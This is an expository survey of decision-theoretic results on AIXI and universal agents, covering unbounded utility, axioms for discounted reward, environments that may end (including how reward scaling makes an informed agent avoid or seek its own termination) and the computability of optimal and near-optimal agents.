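For example, let u be 1 if a machine never breaks and 0 if it ever does. Histories in which it breaks later and later all have utility 0, but they approach a history in which it never breaks, which has utility 1. Utility jumps up at the limit, so a best policy exists in every environment. There is still no truncation point, because the machine could break after any number of safe steps. An agent that plans n steps ahead cannot distinguish a policy that protects the machine from one that delays the breakdown until step n + 1.

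Mennen relaxes continuity in another way. His condition concerns only the agent's actions and applies to each program separately, so truncation points can differ between programs, with no upper limit across them. He also assumes bounded utility. Since finitely many programs hold all but a small share of the prior weight, the latest of their truncation points then works for the whole mixture with a small additional error.

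### Expected utility without a bound

A continuous utility function is bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts, because for some N the first N steps of any history determine its utility to within ε, and there are only finitely many beginnings of that length. If utility is unbounded, expected utility may not exist.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for a single decision. An agent enters a whole number into an unknown device, which returns another whole number, and the agent's utility depends on the result. Its hypotheses include all computable functions that fit the inputs tried so far. De Blanc makes two assumptions:

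- Every such function has a positive prior weight, and a computable function of a program's position in a list of all programs gives a positive lower bound on the weight. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge for any untried input. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

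Suppose utility equals the number the device returns. Under AIXI's prior, the hypothesis that the device returns 2ⁿ for every untried input has weight at least c/n² for some constant c, because a program for it needs only about 2 log₂ n bits more than a fixed length. The hypothesis therefore contributes at least c · 2ⁿ/n² to expected utility. This bound is about 10c for n = 10, 2,600c for n = 20 and 4.5 × 10¹¹ · c for n = 50.

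A prior could shrink much faster than this, so de Blanc's proof uses numbers that outgrow every computable function. Let B(x) be the largest result that any of the first x programs returns for the chosen input, ignoring programs that never finish. For every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Otherwise, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. But some program computes its own position p in the list and returns F(p), so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

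For each program that returns a number, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the known data and whose utility on the untried input is at least that number. The reciprocal of the hypothesis's weight has a computable upper bound, and B exceeds that bound infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum cannot converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and assign a utility to each infinite sequence of percepts. The new theorem requires a program that computes, for certain finite sequences of percepts, a lower bound on the utility of every infinite sequence that begins that way. These bounds must have no upper limit. One utility function that qualifies is the number of steps before an alarm first sounds, or 0 if it never sounds. Its value is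 known once the alarm has sounded, so the program can use that value as the bound.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and it is undefined if the corresponding condition also holds for negative utility. More experience does not fix this, because the proof uses environments that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce percepts of enormous utility.

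The difference in expected utility between two policies also has no well-defined value. The later percepts in these environments do not depend on the agent's actions, but the same construction works for environments that give the enormous utility only after one particular action, and for others that give it only after a different action. The later percepts therefore cannot be ignored when comparing policies.

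### Ways to restore convergence

De Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest solution, since it guarantees that expected utility converges. The designer then has to choose how utility levels off. If n steps without an alarm have utility n/(n + 1,000), going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises utility from 0.5 to 0.667, but going from one million to two million raises it only from 0.9990 to 0.9995. The constant 1,000 is again a time scale. A bound alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists, as the delayed prize shows.

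Another option is to change the prior. For the expected value of an unbounded utility of this kind to converge, the prior must either exclude some computable environments or give some of them less weight than any computable lower bound allows. Such a prior would no longer weigh environments by simplicity alone.

De Blanc also mentions using a smaller class of environments. For example, if the n-th environment in a list has weight 2⁻ⁿ and can yield at most n units of utility, expected utility is at most 2. But with a smaller class, the agent can never learn that it is in an excluded environment.

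An uncomputable utility function can also fall outside the theorem. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he writes, has a finite expectation. The expectation is finite under the example prior in his paper, which gives the i-th program a weight of about 2⁻ⁱ, but infinite under AIXI's weights of 2⁻ᴷ. Some environments output a whole number in binary and then only zeros. Among numbers with j + 1 binary digits, at least half have a complexity of about j or more. Together, the environments for those numbers contribute at least a constant times 1/j to the expected complexity, and the sum of 1/j over all j is infinite.

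The theorem also does not cover utility functions that depend on more than percepts, such as Mennen's. De Blanc thought the argument might extend to some of them, so Mennen assumed bounded utility.

Heinisch points out that expected utility stays finite, even without a bound on utility, if the agent has finitely many percepts and a finite horizon. But the last steps may then dominate the decision. If an event at step n has a utility of 2ⁿ and a probability proportional to 1/n², an agent with a horizon of 100 steps gets over 99.8 per cent of its expected utility from the last ten.

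Heinisch proposes representing infinite utilities with the Levi-Civita numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities and which a computer can approximate. An agent using them could rank an infinite loss below every finite one. De Blanc's sums would still not converge, because the terms of a convergent series must shrink to zero in this number system too.

### When preferences amount to discounted reward

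One can start from preferences, rather than a utility function, and ask which conditions make them equivalent to maximising discounted reward. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans examined how impatience follows from conditions on preferences over infinite consumption streams, including continuity and stationarity. Stationarity means that the preference between two streams stays the same if both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same first-period consumption.

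Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider preferences between lotteries over finite histories. They begin with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.
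- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The continuity axiom concerns probabilities and does not imply that utility is continuous over infinite histories. The four axioms hold exactly when the expectation of some utility function represents the preferences. One can then define the reward at each step as the change in utility, but this reward may depend on the whole history.

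For the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiply the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. All five axioms hold exactly when utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t.

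The search utility 1/s does not satisfy the fifth axiom. Finding the object at step 1 instead of step 2 raises the utility by 1/2, and finding it at step 2 instead of step 3 raises it by 1/6. If an unsuccessful step comes first, these differences become 1/6 and 1/12. The delay divides the first difference by 3 and the second by 2, so no single factor γ(t) fits both. A utility of 0.95ˢ satisfies the axiom, with a factor of 0.95 after an unsuccessful step and 0 after success.

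Bowling and colleagues relate their axiom to a condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, that adding the same first step to two histories never reverses a preference between them. Together with the first four axioms, this condition gives the same formula, except that γ(t) may be greater than 1. The formula follows because u(t followed by h), as a function of h, must represent the same preferences as u(h), and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to its scale and zero point.

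The discount factor in this theorem may vary from step to step. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed factor cannot express all preferences that might be rational, and gave three additional axioms for a factor that depends on the state and action. Quadratic weights depend on the step number, so they do not fit the formula if the agent's observations leave out the time. If each observation includes the time, a factor of k/(k+2) at step k reproduces them exactly. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer geometric weights to power weights when the agent observes the time.

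These axioms also do not guarantee that a best policy exists when the future is infinite. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues use a form of the overtaking criterion. Suppose an agent can take a prize at any step k, which gives a reward of 1 with probability k/(k+1) and 0 otherwise. With γ(t) = 1 at every step, all five axioms hold, but taking the prize one step later is always better.

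### Best policies without a reward function

Other preferences guarantee an optimal policy even though no reward function can represent them. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study agents that have finitely many actions and observations and stop after a fixed number of steps. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy after every history that can occur.

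Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that one policy is best at every time, as a counterexample in the paper shows. The agent wants to play a certain action as often as possible if one particular opening is certain to have occurred, and as rarely as possible otherwise. Chance decides whether that opening occurs, so at the start the best plan never plays the action. Once the opening has occurred, playing the action is better, so no policy is best at both times.

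A limit on expected cost can cause the same conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides whether speeding gives a reward of 2 or 1. Speeding costs 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. Before the toss, the best plan is to speed only if the reward is 2. Once the toss has set the reward at 2, speeding for certain has an expected cost of 1 and breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate the independence axiom.

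Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists if the preferences are also consistent. Consistency requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after both are mixed with the same C. This is weaker than independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference. They work backwards from the last step, as in an expectimax tree, but only have to rank the available actions, not give them numerical values.

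Two examples in the paper meet this condition, although no reward function expresses them. In one, the agent compares lotteries by one expected utility and uses another only to break ties. In the other, the agent prefers any lottery that rules out an unacceptable event to any lottery that might include it, and among the risky lotteries it prefers a lower probability of the event.

The paper also considers agents that remember only certain features of their history. If the preferences meet the three conditions, such an agent has an optimal policy exactly when all histories with the same length and the same remembered features share at least one optimal action.

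The existence theorem requires the fixed last step. In the delayed prize example, ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies completeness, transitivity and consistency, but no policy is best when the future is infinite.

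## Environments that may end, and whether the value can be computed

An agent can collect later rewards, or reach a complete history, only if it keeps receiving percepts. AIXI's mixture does not guarantee this, because its probabilities may add up to less than one. The usual formulas for value differ in how they treat the missing probability.

### Where the missing probability goes

A program in the mixture may halt, or it may run forever without producing another percept. In either case, it adds nothing to the probability of any later percept.

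Suppose a mixture contains two programs, each with weight 1/2. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step. The second gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing. The first percept has probability 1, but the second has probability 1/2, and no other percept accounts for the other half. The shortfall after history h and action a is the semimeasure loss:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

If a second percept does arrive, Bayes' rule removes the second program, and the third percept has probability 1 again.

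A designer cannot exclude programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will keep producing it. The designer can only run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to the probability of a percept sequence once the program has produced that sequence. This gives a lower bound that rises towards the true probability.

Solomonoff proposed rescaling the probabilities of the next percept at every step so that they add up to one, which ignores any program that has stopped. A stricter repair removes every program whose output is finite, even before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, construct a universal computer for which no program can approximate the mixture this stricter repair produces, however long the program runs.

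### Two formulas for value

If the probabilities always add up to one, the following formulas give every policy the same value. The recursive value weights each reward by the chance of reaching it:

(1/Γₖ) · Σₜ Σ γₜrₜ · ν(eₖ … eₜ | h, aₖ … aₜ)

where the outer sum runs over all steps t from k onwards and the inner one over all percepts up to step t. The iterative value weights the whole sum of rewards by the chance of reaching step m, and lets m grow:

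(1/Γₖ) · lim Σ (γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

In the mixture of two programs, let the discount weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

| Last step included | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.6250 | 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | 0.7495 | 0.4995 |
| Limit | 0.7500 | 0.5000 |

The difference of 0.25 comes from the first reward, which has weight 1/2. Half of the probability belongs to a program that stops after giving this reward. The recursive formula counts the reward from this program, but the iterative formula leaves it out because the program's history never reaches later steps.

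More drastically, a constant risk of ending reduces the iterative value of every policy to 0, whatever rewards the policy collects. If the environment ends with probability 0.1 after every step, the chance of reaching step m is about 0.9ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. Under the same risk, a constant reward of 1 still has a recursive value of about 0.34 with γ = 0.95.

Hutter defined AIXI with an infinite horizon by the iterative formula, the chain of max and Σ that defines an expectimax tree. This formula multiplies the sum of all rewards in a complete history by the probability of that history, and Hutter let its last step go to infinity. Leike and Hutter explain that the formula adapts minimax search, the standard method for two-player games, to environments with chance. The planning recursion for V(h), which adds each reward to the value of what follows, gives the recursive value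 instead.

### An environment that pays well and then ends

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which the two formulas lead an agent that knows its environment to very different choices. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a small reward ε, and then the environment continues for ever without further reward.

With ε = 0.01 and the weights above, the first action has a recursive value of 0.5 and the second 0.005, so an agent that maximises recursive value takes the first. Under the iterative formula the first action is worth 0, because the history always ends after the agent takes it. An agent that maximises iterative value therefore takes the second action for every positive ε, and with ε = 0.01 it gives up 99 per cent of the reward it could have had.

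A fixed lifetime does not prevent this. For any last step m after the first, the iterative formula counts only histories that reach step m, so the first action is still worth 0.

The delayed prize shows another form of the same fault. Suppose the environment ends as soon as the agent takes the prize. The recursive value does not change, since no reward followed the prize anyway, and an agent with γ = 0.95 still takes it at step 4. But the iterative value of taking the prize is 0 at every step, as is that of never taking it, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

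Leike and Hutter regard the recursive formula as arguably correct because it is the one that maximises expected reward. They take no position on whether to expect an environment to end.

### Lost probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that L(h, a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at the next step. They define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so the interaction stops if no percept arrives.

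They compare this with a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can never leave. Any environment with lost probability can be converted to this model by adding a special percept that has a reward of 0, occurs with exactly the missing probability, and repeats for ever once it has appeared. The new environment's probabilities add up to one, and every policy has the same recursive value in it as in the original, because the only terms added to the sum contain a reward of 0.

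The equivalence holds only for the recursive value. No probability is missing in the new environment, so both formulas give the same number there, which is the recursive value of the original environment.

The agent therefore treats death as worth 0, although nobody specified this number, so its behaviour depends on where the zero point of the reward scale is. If no probability is missing, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c and changes no choice. If some probability is missing, it raises a policy's value by c times the expected share of the discount weight that falls within the agent's lifetime.

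Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, and another gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, both actions are worth 0.5.

| Change to every reward | Value of staying | Value of taking 1 and ending |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the informed agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. An explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others would prevent this.

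They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that an agent that seeks its own destruction is a hazard, and that giving it a safe way to shut down is a difficult design problem.

### What survival teaches the agent

An agent that plans in a mixture treats its survival as evidence that the risk of death is low, as in the justification of hyperbolic discounting. It never observes its own death, so its experience can only favour hypotheses in which that risk is lower.

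Suppose the agent considers two environments that produce the same percepts. In the risky one it dies with probability 0.1 at each step, and in the safe one it never dies. The agent initially gives the risky environment a weight of 0.9.

| Steps survived | Weight of the safe environment | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.039 |
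| 50 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

If the agent is in fact in the risky environment, the risk is still 0.1 at step 51. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, the weight of a risky environment relative to its rescaled, safe counterpart never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it. As the agent survives more danger, its behaviour moves further from that of the informed agent.

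This is a correct application of Bayes' rule. An agent in the risky environment has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps, so if the initial weights were reasonable, most agents that survive that long are in the safe environment.

For AIXI itself, Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated risk of death along the actual history goes to zero, in risky computable environments as well as safe ones. This result matters little where the risk is constant, since the agent almost surely dies before the limit becomes relevant. The result is substantial only if the risks shrink fast enough to leave the agent a positive chance of living for ever.

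The result also covers only the actions that the agent takes. An agent lowers its estimate of the chance of death only by taking risks and surviving them. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the deadly environment and its safe counterpart predict the same percepts along its history, and the agent never revises its belief that jumping may kill it.

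### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Wyeth also calls interpreting it as death insufficiently justified in the forum post *AIXI with general utility functions*, which presents the paper's December 2025 update. A program that gets stuck in an endless computation fails to predict what comes next, which is different from predicting that the world will end.

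On their alternative reading, the missing probability belongs to possible continuations of the history, but the agent has no idea which ones. A semimeasure ν then represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability ν gives it. Such a set is called a credal set in the literature on imprecise probability.

An agent with many distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

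∫ ν(u ≥ b) db

with b running from 0 to infinity. With ordinary probabilities this is just another way to write the expected utility, as the area under the curve that shows the probability of getting at least b.

Suppose a policy leads to a utility of 0.8 with probability 0.5 and a utility of 0.4 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is missing from the start, and no history has a utility below 0.1. A utility of at least 0.1 is then certain. A utility above 0.1 and up to 0.4 has a guaranteed probability of 0.8, and one above 0.4 and up to 0.8 has a guaranteed probability of 0.5. The integral is

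0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.54

Assigning the lowest possible utility, 0.1, to the missing probability of 0.2 gives the same number: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so the agent chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

In the standard setting, where rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation brings no further reward. The Choquet integral of the discounted sum then equals the recursive value, and the death and ignorance readings lead to the same actions.

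They differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment ends before the reward arrives. The weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Recursive value | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent prefers the safe action if it interprets the missing probability as the chance of death. If it interprets that probability as ignorance, it prefers action 2, because it considers 1 the lowest possible reward, even after a program stops producing output.

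Under the ignorance reading, the ranking of policies also no longer depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If every reward rises by c, so does the worst possible reward, and the value of every policy rises by the same amount. In the example where the agent either stays or takes a reward of 1 and the environment ends, the two actions remain tied for every c.

When utility is defined over whole histories, only the death reading requires the designer to also assign a utility to every finite history at which the agent might die. Suppose utility is 1 − 1/s if a machine first breaks at step s, and 1 if it never breaks. If the percepts stop after three steps with the machine intact, a designer could reasonably assign a utility of 1. The Choquet integral would use 0.75, since the machine might break at step 4. The death reading therefore allows some preferences that no Choquet integral reproduces.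 Under either reading, a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous.

Choosing the worst case is a further assumption. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities might be better. They call their analysis exploratory, and several of their proofs are only sketches.

### Degrees of uncomputability

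No program can compute AIXI exactly, but some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is enumerable, or lower semicomputable, if a program can produce estimates that converge to it from below. It is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, whether or not they do so from below. In both cases, it may be impossible to tell how close the current estimate is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit computability as approximation to arbitrary but unknown precision.

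The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" they need before a condition that a program can check.

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | Answer and stop | Is this number prime? |
| Σ₁ | Confirm a yes, but perhaps never a no | Does this program ever halt? |
| Δ₂ | Revise its answer finitely often, ending with the right one | What is the shortest program for this string? |
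| Π₂ | Not even converge on the answer in general | Does this program go on producing output for ever? |
| Δ₃ | Converge on the answer if it can also ask whether programs halt | Includes every Π₂ question |

The second-to-last example has the form "for every n, there is a time by which the program has produced n symbols". Putting another "there is" in front of such a question gives a Σ₃ question. Δ₄ is one level above Δ₃.

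Δ₂ is the level of limit computability, the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate. Leike and Hutter require any ideal agent to be limit computable, because an ideal that nobody can approximate could not guide research.

### How hard each agent is

Leike and Hutter classify agents by value formula and horizon. An agent is near-optimal if its value always stays within a chosen ε of the best. In the table, the first level in each cell is sufficient to compute the agent. The level in brackets is a lower bound, because the agent's choices could be used to answer every question at that level.

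| Agent | Horizon | Optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, recursive value | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ (Σ₁) | Δ₂ (Σ₁) |
| AIXI, recursive value | Infinite, discounted | Δ₃ (Σ₁) | Δ₂ (Σ₁) |
| AIXI, iterative value | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ (Σ₁) | Δ₂ (Σ₁) |
| AIXI, iterative value | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ (Π₂) | Δ₃ (Π₂) |
| Informed agent, environment may end, recursive value | Either | Δ₃ (Π₂) | Δ₂ (Σ₁) |
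| Informed agent, environment may end, iterative value | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ (Π₂) | Δ₂ (Σ₁) |
| Informed agent, environment may end, iterative value | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ (Σ₃) | Δ₃ (Π₂) |
| Informed agent, environment never ends | Either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

For a fixed lifetime of m steps, the results concern a method that takes any m and returns a policy. For a single m, the right policy is trivially computable. Only finitely many policies differ within m steps, so some program prints the right one, even if nobody knows which program does.

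Replacing a fixed lifetime with an infinite discounted horizon does not make the recursive value any less computable, but it moves the iterative value one level up the arithmetical hierarchy.

The lower bounds for AIXI hold for universal computers that Leike and Hutter constructed to prove them, and those for the informed agent hold for particular environments. Both of their papers and Leike's thesis state that AIXI is not limit computable. The bounds in the table establish this for the iterative value with discounting, but they leave open whether exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable for the recursive value.

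A weaker result holds for every universal computer, namely that no program computes AIXI, either with a fixed lifetime or with discounting. Suppose one did. A computable environment could then compute AIXI's actions and give a reward of 0 until the agent first departs from them, and 1 from then on. This environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. As AIXI follows its policy and receives only zeros, the value it expects from that policy shrinks towards 0 and eventually falls below w. But deviating is worth at least w, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so its weight has not fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

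### Ties between actions

An optimal agent is hard to compute partly because two actions may have exactly the same value. Either action would do, but a program that has only converging estimates cannot recognise the tie. If both actions have value 0.6, the estimates may be 0.61 and 0.59 at one moment and 0.599 and 0.601 at the next. Their order may keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. Deciding ties takes one level more than estimating the values, which is why the optimal agents in the table are one level above the near-optimal ones.

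The problem disappears if we accept an error of up to ε. The program keeps its current choice unless another action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2. The estimates eventually change too little to keep causing switches, so the program changes its choice only finitely often, and the value of its final choice is within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a grid.

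Small errors at successive steps can add up, but the agent can keep the total below ε by allowing an error of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance may shrink at any computable rate without affecting the level of computability.

### Why the iterative value is harder

If rewards are not negative, the recursive value of a plan can only rise as one includes more steps. The estimated probabilities also rise as the programs run longer. A computation that increases the number of steps and the running time together therefore approaches the true sum from below. This sum must then be divided by the probability of the history so far and by Γₖ. The estimates of these divisors also rise, so the estimates of the quotient converge but may fall along the way. The optimal recursive value is thus limit computable.

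Including another step can lower the iterative value, as it did from 0.5 to 0.375 in the two-program example. A reward counts only if the history continues forever, so the agent has to determine whether programs keep producing output, which is a Π₂ question.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. After the other action, the environment searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and gives a reward of 1 each time it finds another pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs. The second action has an iterative value of 1 if there are and 0 if there are not, because the environment would then eventually search forever without producing another percept. An agent that maximises iterative value has to settle this open problem before it can choose.

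With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven pairs carry more than 99 per cent of the weight, so the choice is easy with the recursive value. A fixed lifetime of m steps makes the choice manageable even with the iterative value, since the agent only needs to know whether there are m pairs.

Leike and Hutter use the same construction with an arbitrary Π₂ question in place of the twin primes. They build a universal mixture that gives half its weight to such an environment, and show that the two actions then differ in value by at least 1/8. Even an agent allowed an error of 1/9 would therefore have to answer the question. But combining the recursive value with a small permitted error gives a limit-computable version of AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon.

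Limit computability guarantees very little about speed. We can stop the program at any time and read off an action, but we cannot know whether it has run long enough for its answer to settle.

For the Choquet integral, Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result. The optimal value is lower semicomputable if the environment and the utility function both are, and the utility function is also continuous and never negative. As programs run longer, probability moves from the unknown part, which is assigned its lowest possible utility, to known continuations that are at least as good, so the estimate can never fall. Under the death reading, the estimate can fall if rewards may be negative, because a history that at first seemed to end with no further reward may turn out to continue with a reward of −1. Wyeth and Hutter point out that lower semicomputability does not directly improve the result on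 near-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability.

### What a computable discount contributes

An informed agent whose environment never ends needs a computable discount to know when its converging estimate of the value is close enough to stop. The truncation bound gives a depth beyond which all later rewards together contribute less than ε/2 to the value. To find this depth, the agent has to compute the remaining discount weight, which it can do for geometric and quadratic weights.

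The probabilities up to that depth are computable too. Since they add up to one, a program can keep improving its lower bounds for all possible percepts until the bounds add up to 0.999, when each must be within 0.001 of the true probability. The whole calculation is finite, so a near-optimal informed agent is computable.

This method does not work for AIXI, because the lower bounds on its mixture's probabilities may never add up to nearly one, and a program cannot tell whether the missing probability is lost or just slow to appear. Leike and Hutter's proof for AIXI does not use truncation. It requires only that the discount weights be lower semicomputable and the rewards nonnegative. The universal discount 2^−K(k) meets the condition on weights, although no program can find a truncation depth for it.

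A computable discount could replace the requirement on rewards. If some rewards are negative, the sum may fall as the number of steps grows, but up to a fixed depth it contains only finitely many limit-computable terms, and the discount limits the effect of later rewards.

Even a computable discount does not help in computing the iterative value. The truncation bound relies on later steps adding only a little to the value, but under the iterative formula, an ending far beyond the truncation depth still cancels all the rewards before it.

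### Agents that explore for information

The horizon matters again for agents that seek information. Leike and Hutter consider two such agents. One maximises the entropy (unpredictability) of its percepts, and the other maximises the information its percepts give about the environment. Both have limit-computable near-optimal versions if they plan up to a finite last step. For an infinite discounted horizon, the proof gives only the weaker bound Δ₃. Unlike total reward, entropy may fall as the agent includes more steps.

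Lost probability can also mislead an agent of the first kind. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, action α would reveal which of two environments is real, but it produces a percept only 10 per cent of the time. Action β produces a percept 50 per cent of the time, but always the same one. With these incomplete probabilities, the entropy is 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 bits for β, so the agent prefers β, even though it learns nothing from it. Leike and Hutter therefore define these agents with rescaled probabilities.

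The same paper presents a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The agent is a version of BayesExp that uses near-optimal policies in place of optimal ones. BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes one step as AIXI would.

The construction requires a threshold εₖ that shrinks to zero while the ratio Hₖ(εₖ)/(k · εₖ) also shrinks to zero, where Hₖ is the effective horizon at step k. With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 1/√k, the ratio is about 0.9 at step 10,000 and 0.13 at step one million, and keeps falling. With quadratic weights, Hₖ(ε) is about k/ε, so the ratio is about 1/ε² and grows as the threshold shrinks.
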